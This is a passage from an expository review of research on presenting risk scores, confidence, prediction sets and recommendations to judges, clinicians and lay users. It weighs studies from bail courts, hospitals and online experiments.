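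Court staff may react less to framing, such as the "75% Likely Arrest-Free" in Montana's reports. Zottola and colleagues tested success against failure framing with their 246 court professionals and found no difference in recommendations. At least some participants probably used the risk information, because when the defendant was white, they recommended release with conditions, rather than without, more often for a high risk than for a low one. The level of risk made no such difference when the defendant was Black. Courts therefore have little evidence that adopting success framing will lead them to release more people, and the way their staff apply the same score to different defendants may matter more.

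### Words for probabilities

European rules on medicines define labels for how often side effects occur. "Common" means in 1 to 10% of patients, but few readers interpret it that way. *Words or numbers?* (2014) pooled 10 studies in which people read either the label or a number and then estimated how likely the side effect was. On average, those who read "common" gave estimates 35 percentage points higher than those who read a number, and those who read "rare" gave estimates 10 points higher. Much of this gap comes from the official definitions, because in ordinary English something that happens to one person in twenty is hardly common. Even among those who read a number, only 9 to 50%, depending on the study, gave the correct probability afterwards.

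Other phrases can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a risk. Ancker and colleagues describe one study in which phrases made small probabilities seem larger than the numbers did, and large ones seem smaller. A display that uses the word "unlikely" therefore has no predictable bias that a reader could learn to correct.

Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked whether words also change what people do. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom through an online platform and gave them lottery tickets that paid either £2 or nothing. For each of five tickets, 149 participants saw the chance of winning as a phrase and the other 51 saw it as a percentage. The phrases came from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines each one as a range of probabilities.

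Participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. The computer drew a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than the price. The best strategy was to name their true minimum, because a higher price risked losing an offer they would have accepted and a lower one risked selling for less than they wanted. The table shows the average results in pence and the percentages the first group later gave for the phrases.

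| Phrase | Percentage shown to the other group | Average translation (range) | Price after phrase | Price after percentage | Average payout of ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% | 10% (0 to 95) | 76 | 75 | 2 |
| Unlikely | 25% | 27% (0 to 80) | 89 | 98 | 50 |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 47% (2 to 100) | 109 | 120 | 100 |
| Likely | 75% | 69% (25 to 100) | 140 | 154 | 150 |
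| Virtually certain | 99% | 92% (20 to 100) | 163 | 173 | 198 |

People who read the phrases put lower prices on the last three tickets. Misreading could explain some of this, since they took "likely" to mean 69% on average instead of 75%. Bodenberger and Thommes therefore repeated the comparison using only people whose translations were close to the intended number. They still found gaps of 14 pence for "about as likely as not" and 23 pence for "likely", but the gap for "virtually certain" was small and not statistically significant. They attribute the result to *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. Someone who guesses that "likely" means 75% still can't be sure the sender meant that.

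Only 51 people in the experiment saw percentages, and none of the differences was significant at the 5% level before the matching. Both groups also wanted about 75 pence for a ticket worth 2 pence on average, so many participants may not have understood the pricing rule. The results are hard to apply to risk scores, because the tickets offered a prize and a risk score usually describes a harm. Bodenberger and Thommes cite earlier research suggesting that ambiguity aversion may be confined to fairly likely gains. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge who reads that someone is "likely" to be arrested would be stricter or more lenient than one who reads "75%".

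Translating a display adds another source of error. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, asked 250 people, 50 in each of five languages, to match 18 probability phrases to pictures of coloured tiles. Several phrases meant clearly different probabilities in different languages. When 40% of the tiles were coloured, Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 phrases to describe the chance of drawing a coloured tile, while Mandarin speakers used seven. Some of the differences come from the translations, since the French and German versions of "likely" were *possible* and *möglich*, both meaning "possible". But translators of real displays can make the same choice, and a percentage such as "20%" avoids the problem.

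### Graphs and icon arrays

An *icon array* is a grid of symbols, often 100 human figures, in which the coloured ones represent the people who will have the outcome. For a person with a 20% risk, the display would colour 20 of 100 figures and leave 80 grey. Designers use such pictures to help people understand a risk, but a picture can also change how large the risk seems without improving understanding.

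The evidence that graphs help is strongest for specific tasks. According to Ancker and colleagues, people remember a risk better from an array of human figures than from an array of blocks, and they calculate better from a bar chart with the numbers printed on it than from the chart or the numbers alone. Benda reports that adding a graph to the numbers helps people work out the difference between two risks. That would help a caseworker compare a family's risk with and without a service, but it matters less when the display shows a single score.

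Making a risk easier to understand doesn't necessarily change people's decisions. In *Too Worried to Judge* (2018), participants found icons easier to understand than written frequencies. For a case about breast cancer, their average difficulty rating was 3.0 with icons and 4.1 with text, but their recommendations were almost identical, at 7.35 and 7.34.

A graph that leaves out the people without the outcome makes a risk look bigger. If it shows 20 coloured figures without the 80 grey ones, readers have to remember that the 20 cases come from a hundred people. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this effect as strong, though only about half of the findings showed it. They give the same rating to the evidence that a complete icon array makes a risk seem smaller than the number alone does. That rating looks generous, because five of the 12 findings showed no difference. Adding a complete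 array beside the number hardly ever changed people's perceptions, so this is safer than replacing the number with the array.

The shape of a graph can affect choices that involve money. Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley (2020), in *Let's Gamble*, had 300 online workers choose between lotteries and guaranteed payments. Each worker saw the chance of winning as text or as one of five kinds of picture. The researchers measured how far people's choices departed from the lottery's average payout:

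Relative risk premium = (average payout − guaranteed amount the person considers equally good) ÷ average payout

A score of 0 means that a person values the lottery at its average payout, and a negative score means that they overvalue it. The median score was 0 for icon arrays, 0.02 for plain text and −0.66 for a partly filled triangle. Someone with a score of −0.66 would want about 42 points for a lottery worth 25. People judge areas poorly, and a triangle makes this worse because its width changes with its height. Since plain text did nearly as well as icon arrays, the main practical lesson is to avoid shapes whose areas people have to estimate.

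### Uncertainty about the probability

A 20% risk of arrest already expresses uncertainty, since nobody knows whether a given person will be among the 20 in 100 who are arrested. Trevena and colleagues call this randomness of future events *aleatory* uncertainty. The model's developers may also be unsure whether 20% is the right figure, perhaps because they had few similar cases to learn from. This lack of knowledge is *epistemic* uncertainty, and a display can show it as a range, such as 10 to 30%.

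A range is useful when a judge can ask for more information before deciding. Suppose one model gives a firm 20% risk of arrest, while another gives equal odds that the true rate for people like this one is 10% or 30%. The overall chance of arrest is 20% in both cases, so a judge who has to decide without learning more should treat them alike. But if the judge can investigate and would order supervision at any risk above 25%, finding out whether the true rate is 10% or 30% could change the decision. The firm 20% gives the judge no such reason to investigate.

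In *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025) compared single percentages with a range in a study of 298 American judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Each participant read about one defendant, charged with either a violent or a non-violent offence, with a stated risk of 30%, 40%, 50% or 30 to 50%. Release decisions did not differ detectably among the four versions. In an earlier talk about the study, *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, Rodriguez reported that participants often mentioned risk when explaining their decisions, but rarely the actual value.

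This result is weak evidence about ranges. Participants also did not detectably respond to whether a defendant's risk was 30% or 50%, a considerable difference. If they gave the number little weight, its format could hardly matter. The study could also have missed a real effect. If equal numbers of people saw each of the four versions, about 75 saw the range. With a release rate near 50%, comparing them with the other 223 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 19 percentage points and would often miss smaller ones.

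The study's range can also be read in two ways. "30 to 50%" could mean that the developers are unsure of the rate, or that people in this category have different risks, some near 30% and others near 50%. In the second case, a judge could reasonably look in the file for signs of where the defendant falls. Any display of a range should state which meaning applies.

Ancker and colleagues' review includes 12 findings on how lay readers of health information respond to a range or similar display instead of a single figure. In five, this made the risk seem larger or more worrying, and the other seven showed no difference. Some readers may focus mostly on the top of the range. Explanations in words, such as a reminder that nobody can predict an individual's future, had no effect in the three findings available. The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave a similar caution about COMPAS scores, saying that they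 identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.

### Confidence scores and prediction sets

Some systems display an answer, such as "pneumonia", with a *confidence score*, the model's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. For a yes-or-no outcome, a confidence score adds nothing to a risk score, because a 20% risk of arrest is the same as 80% confidence in "no arrest". A confidence score is more useful when the display would otherwise show only the answer.

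Showing people a model's confidence can help them judge when to follow its advice without making their decisions more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), online workers used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers who saw the model's confidence followed its advice more when the confidence was high, but they were no more accurate overall than those who didn't see it. The cases that were hard for the model were mostly hard for the workers too.

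When people override a model's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its confidence, they improve the outcome only if more than half of the answers they override are wrong. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each answer, only about 40% of its answers are wrong. A low score indicates that the model may be wrong, but it doesn't give people the knowledge to pick out the wrong answers. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment became less accurate when they saw an AI's uncertain predictions, even though the displayed probabilities showed the uncertainty.

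A *prediction set* replaces the single answer with a short list that contains the true answer at a stated rate, such as 90%. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, works with almost any model that gives each possible answer a probability:

1. The developers take 99 cases with known answers that they did not use to train the model.
2. For each case, they record the probability the model gave to the true answer, and they sort these 99 figures from lowest to highest.
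3. They use the tenth-lowest figure as the cut-off. Suppose it is 15%.
4. For a new case, the display lists every answer to which the model gives at least 15%.

If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 cases, the probability the model gives its true answer is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions in the ranking. Only ten of those positions are below the cut-off, so the list contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. If the model gives pneumonia 70%, bronchitis 20%, cancer 6% and a healthy lung 4%, the doctor sees "pneumonia or bronchitis". A long list shows the doctor that the prediction is uncertain.

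The 90% is an average over all cases, so the lists may be right 97% of the time for common diseases and 60% of the time for a rare one. They are also of little use for the outcomes that courts predict. With the same 15% cut-off, the list for the person with a 20% risk of arrest would be "arrest or no arrest", which is less informative than the 20% figure.

Experiments with image and text labelling have given mixed but fairly encouraging results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets, which vary in length, with fixed-length lists that contained the true answer equally often. People were more accurate with the prediction sets. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with both fixed-length lists and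 the model's single best answer. On easy images, the prediction sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from, mainly when the sets were short.

People may also do better if they have to choose from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports a study of 2,751 participants in which those who could pick only a listed answer were more accurate than those who could also pick another. This suggests that the second group chose answers outside the list too often. A hospital could hardly adopt that rule, because a doctor who knew that the true diagnosis was missing from the list could not enter it.

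### Confidence wording in language models' answers

Language model output usually conveys confidence in sentences, so it has the same problems as probability phrases. Its fluent, assured tone may also have little connection with whether the answer is right, whereas a fixed label such as "likely" is at least based on a score.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read models' answers to test questions, with explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal probability for its answer, participants'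 estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the size of the overestimate may have changed, but length remains a poor guide to accuracy unless someone has checked that it predicts accuracy in the system being used.

Small changes in phrasing may matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 lay people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and were right more often, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that first-person wording works better, because a significant result and a non-significant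 one can differ by very little.

Too much hedging could be as unhelpful as too little. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play a word-guessing game with advice from a language model. Those who saw moderately uncertain wording trusted the advice more and played better than those who saw very confident or very uncertain wording. The result is only a starting point, because the six groups had about 26 people each and the task was a game rather than a real decision. Moderate wording also can't be right for every answer. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that the wording should instead vary with the chance that the answer is correct.

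### Which effects have been repeated

The table counts findings from Ancker and colleagues' review on how likely or worrying lay readers of health information found a risk or benefit.

| Comparison | Found a difference | Found none |
|---|---|---|
| Official side-effect words against their numbers | 12 | 0 |
| Chance of success against chance of failure, for a benefit | 11 | 0 |
| "1 in 5" against "20%" or "20 in 100" | 16 | 6 |
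| Chance of harm against chance of no harm | 4 | 4 |
| A range against a single figure | 5 | 7 |
| "20%" against "20 in 100" | 1 | 5 |
| A number with an icon array against the number alone | 1 | 9 |

Such counts can mislead, because a small study may miss a real effect and several findings can come from the same participants. But the first three rows are consistent enough to rely on. There is also moderate to strong evidence that official side-effect words, framing and the "1 in 5" format change what people intend to do, but little evidence about what they actually do.

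No format effect in this section has a comparable record among professionals. Frequencies made clinicians more cautious in the 2000 study. In the follow-up they affected only some clinicians, and they did not make the 403 judges or the 246 court staff more cautious. Scurich and John found a framing effect, which agrees with much of the health research, but Zottola and colleagues found none in court staff. The lower prices for correctly understood phrases, the overvalued triangle lotteries and the advantage of moderately uncertain wording each come from a single experiment with lay people. An agency has good reason to avoid "1 in 5" and undefined words on its displays, but much less reason to expect that changing "20%" to "20 in 100" will alter what its staff decide.

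## Adding a recommended action to the score

Presenting a risk in a different format seems to change professionals' decisions very little, but recommending an action can change them a good deal. If a display adds "supervise" to "20% risk of arrest", the officer learns that someone considers 20% high enough to act on, which is a value judgement, like the cut-off for a risk category.

### From a probability to an action

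The formula given earlier for choosing a cut-off comes from comparing the average costs of acting and not acting. Let *p* be the probability that the event will happen if nobody acts, *c* the cost of acting needlessly, and *m* the cost of a missed event. Suppose for now that acting always prevents the event and costs nothing when it is needed.

- Acting is a mistake only if the event would not have happened, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*.
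- Doing nothing is a mistake only if the event happens, so its average cost is *p* × *m*.

Acting is the cheaper choice when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *m*)

Two agencies could give opposite recommendations from the same accurate prediction if they weigh errors differently. For example, a person might have a 20% risk of arrest. If one agency thinks failing to supervise someone who is later arrested is three times as bad as supervising someone needlessly, its threshold for supervision is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%, and it should not supervise this person. If another agency thinks it is nine times as bad, its threshold is 10%, and it should supervise them.

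The threshold also depends on how well the action works. If supervision prevents only a share *e* of the arrests that would otherwise happen, *m* in the formula becomes *e* × *m*. If an agency considers a missed arrest nine times as bad, but its supervision prevents only a third of arrests, its threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25% again. An officer who knows that local supervision achieves little would have a good reason to reject the recommendation, even if they accepted the 20% estimate and the agency's view of how bad a missed arrest is.

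### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Agencies often introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed people's decisions. Kentucky's judges already had the predictions when the state added recommendations in June 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this timing to estimate the effect of the recommendations alone.

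Court staff in Kentucky scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on twelve yes-or-no questions, then described the case to a judge by telephone. They could say whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above), but not give the exact score. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether to set money bail, which a defendant has to pay to leave jail. The new law kept the scoring the same but advised judges against money bail for anyone with a low or moderate score. Judges could override this advice by giving just a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The law gave no advice about high scores.

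The law's threshold was much higher than the one judges had been using. About 90% of cases had a low or moderate score, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation meant to match existing practice would have covered scores below 4, whereas the law covered every score below 14.

Albright made two comparisons using more than 130,000 decisions from between March 2011 and June 2013. She left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the mix of those cases would have changed.

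The first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, whom the recommendation covered, with high-risk defendants, whom it did not, before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for the covered defendants relative to the change for the others, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%.

The second comparison was of defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the cut-off were already 6.5 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, partly because judges heard a different label. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The extra 6.2 points are an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who avoided money bail.

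The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so both figures may include the responses of judges who were hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using it, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she estimates that the recommendation had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points near the high-risk cut-off, an increase of 30 to 40%.

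That range is less precise than it looks, because it treats the estimated gaps as exact, and the estimates from before the law use less than three months of data. Cases with a minor charge and a score of 0 provide a simpler and more reassuring check, because the label "low risk" tells a judge almost nothing new about these defendants. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in these cases, from 66%.

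### Why a recommendation might change a judge's mind

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging for the judge. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the public can see a mistake only when a judge is lenient and the defendant then misses court or commits a crime. If the judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have done either. After the law took effect, a judge who had followed the state's recommendation could share the blame with the legislature.

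In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

Suppose that half of the people given money bail can't pay it, and that a judge minds being blamed for misconduct twice as much as jailing someone. This judge will set money bail for any defendant whose risk is above 25%. If a recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 50%. A defendant with a 30% risk is now released without money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

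The costs in this model are the judge's own, and they may be quite different from everyone else's. McKay describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial because he could not pay $7,500. A judge in such a case suffers little from the detention but gets a lot of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A recommendation to release could therefore bring the judge's threshold closer to the one the public would want, or at least to the one its legislators chose.

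The study gives good evidence that the recommendation affected judges' decisions beyond conveying the prediction, but weaker evidence that concern about blame was the reason. Judges may also have deferred to the law or wanted to avoid explaining a departure from it. The reason matters when designing a display because a recommendation from a software company has no legal authority and might give a judge little protection from criticism.

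Other evidence that Albright cites suggests that recommendations matter, though it doesn't show why. After the United States immigration service removed release recommendations from its risk tool, the service's release rate fell by 50%, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found in 2012 that mistakes in calculating the sentence recommended by official guidelines affected the sentence the judge gave.

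### Differences by race

Albright's 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* also compared the law's effects on Black and white defendants. Among defendants with low or moderate scores, judges released 29.8% of Black defendants and 31.2% of white defendants without money bail before the law. The recommendation raised these rates by 9.4 percentage points for Black defendants and 17.5 percentage points for white defendants. A gap also opened between Black and white defendants with the same score.

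Most of the difference came from which judges followed the advice. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few counties more than 30% are. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller for each additional 10 points in the Black share of that judge's defendants. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

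If every judge had followed the recommendation against money bail and set it for all other defendants, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to face it, because a larger share of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. An agency that checked only whether its tool made the same recommendation for the same score would have missed most of this gap.

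Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges less political cover in racially mixed places, but she did not test this directly. The 2025 version leaves out the analysis by race, so these results deserve less confidence than the main one.

### Advice for anaesthetists in Utrecht

Doctors have less reason than judges to fear public blame, at least when the bad outcome is nausea or vomiting after an operation. Researchers at the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands studied two displays of a model that predicts this outcome. The first showed anaesthetists each patient's risk as a percentage, and the second added a recommendation about preventive treatment. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) reports the second study, and *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) compares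 the results of both.

| | Percentage only | Percentage with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Anaesthetists assigned at random to see the risk or not | Patients treated before and after the display was introduced |
| Patients | 12,032 | 1,483 |
| Preventive treatments | About twice as many | 0.5 more per higher-risk patient |
| Nausea or vomiting | 41%, against 43% with usual care | Odds 40% lower than with usual care |

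Both displays led doctors to treat more, but only the second study found a clear benefit to patients. In a group where 43% would otherwise feel sick, a 40% reduction in the odds would lower that to about 31%. The reduction was larger among high-risk patients.

A bare percentage might be hard to use here. When the researchers planned the first trial, they assumed that each preventive drug would cut the risk by about a quarter. A patient with a 60% risk would then have a risk of 45% after one drug, 34% after two and 25% after three. An anaesthetist would have to work this out during an operation and then consider side effects, such as a disturbed heart rhythm. Doctors in the first trial said that using the percentages took considerable mental effort, especially as they usually made such decisions by intuition, and suggested that recommendations would help.

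However, the two studies are not a fair test of percentages against advice. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the second study, 34 had taken part in the first and had received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more regardless of what the screen showed. The second study also covered only patients who stayed in hospital, while the first included many who went home the same day and were less likely to feel sick. A proper test would assign doctors at random to see the percentage with or without the advice.

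It is also unclear why so much extra treatment in the first trial did so little good. Kappen and colleagues think the model may have been too inaccurate, doctors may still have given too few drugs to high-risk patients, or the drugs may have worked less well than expected. The second study makes the last explanation less likely, if its improvement was real.

The researchers concluded that a hospital trying to prevent nearly all nausea should recommend treatment at lower risks and accept using more drugs. In the formula, such a hospital gives little weight to the harm of an unnecessary drug. A hospital more worried about side effects could use the same model and recommend treatment less often.

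### Naming the danger or the action

Advice that people follow readily can do more harm when the model is wrong. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the wording of the advice affects that harm. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training, who each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, whose race and religion the researchers varied at random. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

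Some participants had no AI advice. The others saw output from one of two language models. The researchers had trained one of these models to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The output was either *prescriptive*, recommending that the participant call for police or medical help, or *descriptive*, flagging a risk of violence or showing no flag.

Neither group called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men without advice, but both did when the biased model recommended what to do. Among clinicians given these recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 40% chance of a police call to 50%. When the biased model only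 flagged a risk of violence, the differences by race and religion were small and not statistically significant.

The flags may have prevented bias mainly by having little influence, so the case for descriptive wording may be weaker than it looks. The table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the model indicated that they should be called.

| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
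|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Non-experts had no detectable response to the flags, even when the model was unbiased. A display that people ignore passes on neither the model's bias nor anything useful. Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's, which is the selective reliance a designer would hope for. However, the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is on the border of statistical significance. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it recommended the police so often.

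The evidence for descriptive wording is also stronger for religion than for race. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the effect of a man's religion clearly differed between the two kinds of biased advice. For race, the difference could be due to chance among both clinicians and non-experts. The study measured bias but not whether people chose the right kind of help, so it can't show which wording led to better decisions overall.

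The results suggest that naming an action influences people beyond the information it conveys. Participants already knew that they should call the police if they expected violence, so a flag for violence gave them nearly the same information as a recommendation to call, yet they followed the recommendation much more than the flag.

*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, argues that even without a recommended action, descriptive information can favour some goals over others. For instance, a bail display that shows the risk of arrest usually doesn't show the chance that a defendant will lose a job while in jail.

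### When the score alone changes the balance

A bare score might therefore lead people to give more weight to the risk it measures and less to everything else. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this with 2,140 lay people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. About half judged criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest judged applications for government home improvement loans. The instructions explained the competing aims, such as protecting a defendant's liberty or helping people on low incomes.

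Someone who sees a score might detain more people because they now think the risk is higher, or because they now tolerate less risk. To separate these effects, Green and Chen had some participants estimate the risk and others make the decisions, with and without a score in each case, because asking the same person for both would have drawn attention to risk even without a score. They used the average estimate for a defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the deciders believed.

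The table shows the main results. The last row, calculated from the published statistical model, is the estimated risk at which a typical participant would be equally likely to decide either way.

| | Defendants, no score | Defendants, score | Loans, no score | Loans, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Detained or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
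| Detained or refused at an estimated risk of 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| Tipping point | 46% | 45% | 69% | 52% |

For defendants, the score hardly changed the level of risk at which participants switched from release to detention, but it made their decisions follow risk more closely. They detained fewer people whose estimated risk was low and more whose estimated risk was high. For loans, the score made participants think applicants were much safer. Green and Chen estimate that this change alone would have cut refusals from 22.2% to 14.9%, but participants also became less tolerant of risk, and refusals ended up at 23.2%.

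Participants don't seem to have noticed the change. Those who saw a score were less likely than the others to say that decisions should depend on risk.

Greater agreement among people's risk estimates may be a simpler explanation for part of the result for defendants. Suppose everyone detains any defendant whose risk they estimate at above 45%. Without a score, estimates vary widely, so some people will detain a defendant whose average estimate is only 30%. With a score, estimates move closer together, and almost nobody puts that defendant above 45%. Decisions would then follow the average estimate more closely, even though nobody had changed how they weighed risk against liberty. Green and Chen say they could rule out greater confidence as the explanation, but that doesn't rule out greater agreement, and testing for it would require each decider's own estimate.

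Greater agreement can't explain the loan results, because it should have made people less likely to refuse applicants with a low estimated risk, not more. Scale distortion, described earlier, might explain them. Participants without a score may have said "38%" because they had little idea what a typical default rate was, and simply refused the riskiest fifth or so of applicants. A score would then correct their estimates without changing which applicants seemed riskier than the rest. The tipping points for loans are also rough, since nearly all applicants had estimated risks well below them.

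If the change in weighing was real, whether it was a fault depends on the balance people should have struck. For defendants, it could reasonably be called a correction. Green and Chen's simulations suggest that the change in weighing alone reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, and also reduced the share of people detained who would have caused no trouble. But the gap in detention between Black and white defendants grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points, so someone who cares more about equal treatment than about how many people are in jail might not welcome the change.

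For loans, it looks more like a fault. A tipping point of 69% implies that participants without a score considered a default less than half as bad as a needless refusal, while a tipping point of 52% implies treating the two as almost equally bad. The second view might suit a bank, but the government programme was meant to lend to people whom banks turn away.

Green and Chen's main objection is that such a change would alter public policy without anyone deciding to do so. The objection is fair, but it also applies to decisions made without a score, because no legislature had chosen 69% either. Kentucky at least stated the threshold for its recommendation in a public law, so people who thought it too lenient or too strict could argue for a different one.

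## Too much information: model internals, extra detail and repeated alerts

Many displays surround a risk score with the factors behind it, their weights and an explanation. The extra detail can help people find a model's mistakes, but it can also cause *information overload*, in which judgement gets worse because a person can't attend to everything. Overload can come from too much detail about one case, such as a ten-page printout on a defendant for a judge, or from too many outputs, such as a hundred short alerts in a nurse's shift. Shortening the printout may help the judge, but shortening each alert would do little for the nurse, who would still be interrupted a hundred times.

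### Showing people how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 lay people on Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. In the first experiment, 1,250 people judged flats on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its size, number of bedrooms and distance from the subway, and those with a model also saw the same predicted price, rounded to the nearest $100,000.

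The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some people had a model that used two of the facts, and others had one that used all eight. Within each of these groups, some people also saw the model's *coefficients*, the amounts by which it multiplies each fact, while the rest saw only its prediction. The two-fact model is simple enough to work out by hand:

Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

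Participants practised on ten flats and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers had invented one of them, a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, to make the model fail. The model prices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even when the flat has only one bedroom.

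People who saw the two-fact model's coefficients guessed its predictions best. But on the ordinary flats, their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than the estimates of people who used the eight-fact model without coefficients. Staying closer would have helped, since the model alone was more accurate than the people using it. On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see coefficients corrected the inflated price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, had much the same results.

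The evidence from the other odd flat is harder to interpret. It was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom flat that sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model priced it at $1,190,000. In the first experiment, showing the coefficients had no significant effect on how far people's estimates were from the model's price (p = 0.24), but a significant effect on how far they were from the sale price (p < 0.001). These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the two prices that moves $50,000 away from one must move $50,000 closer to the other. The second experiment's results were more consistent with each other, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.008 for the same two measures. In both experiments, people without a model priced this flat more accurately than people with one.

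### Did overload cause the mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people were too busy with the coefficients to notice the odd layout. They developed this explanation partly after seeing the results. Before the first experiment, they predicted that the way they presented the model would affect how well people corrected its mistakes, but they didn't predict whether it would help or hurt. They also didn't measure how demanding people found the task or what people looked at.

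If overload was the cause, eight coefficients should do more harm than two. On the three-bathroom flat, the effect of showing coefficients did not differ significantly between the two models (p = 0.07 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second). Two coefficients and a fixed deduction also seem unlikely to overwhelm anyone. On the ordinary flats, people who saw eight coefficients did have the largest errors, both in guessing the model's predictions and in estimating prices. But the researchers made that comparison afterwards, and the eight-fact model also subtracted money for extra rooms, which may have confused people or made them distrust it.

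Anchoring may also have contributed, because each person's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they chose their own price. People who knew the coefficients could guess the inflated price fairly well, while those who didn't know them guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout. Both groups may then have chosen prices close to their own guesses.

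People may instead have learned the model's rule and applied it themselves. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants priced each flat before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who had seen the two-fact model's coefficients on earlier flats gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did. Someone who has learned that a bathroom is worth $350,000 may think a flat with three bathrooms is expensive without consulting the model.

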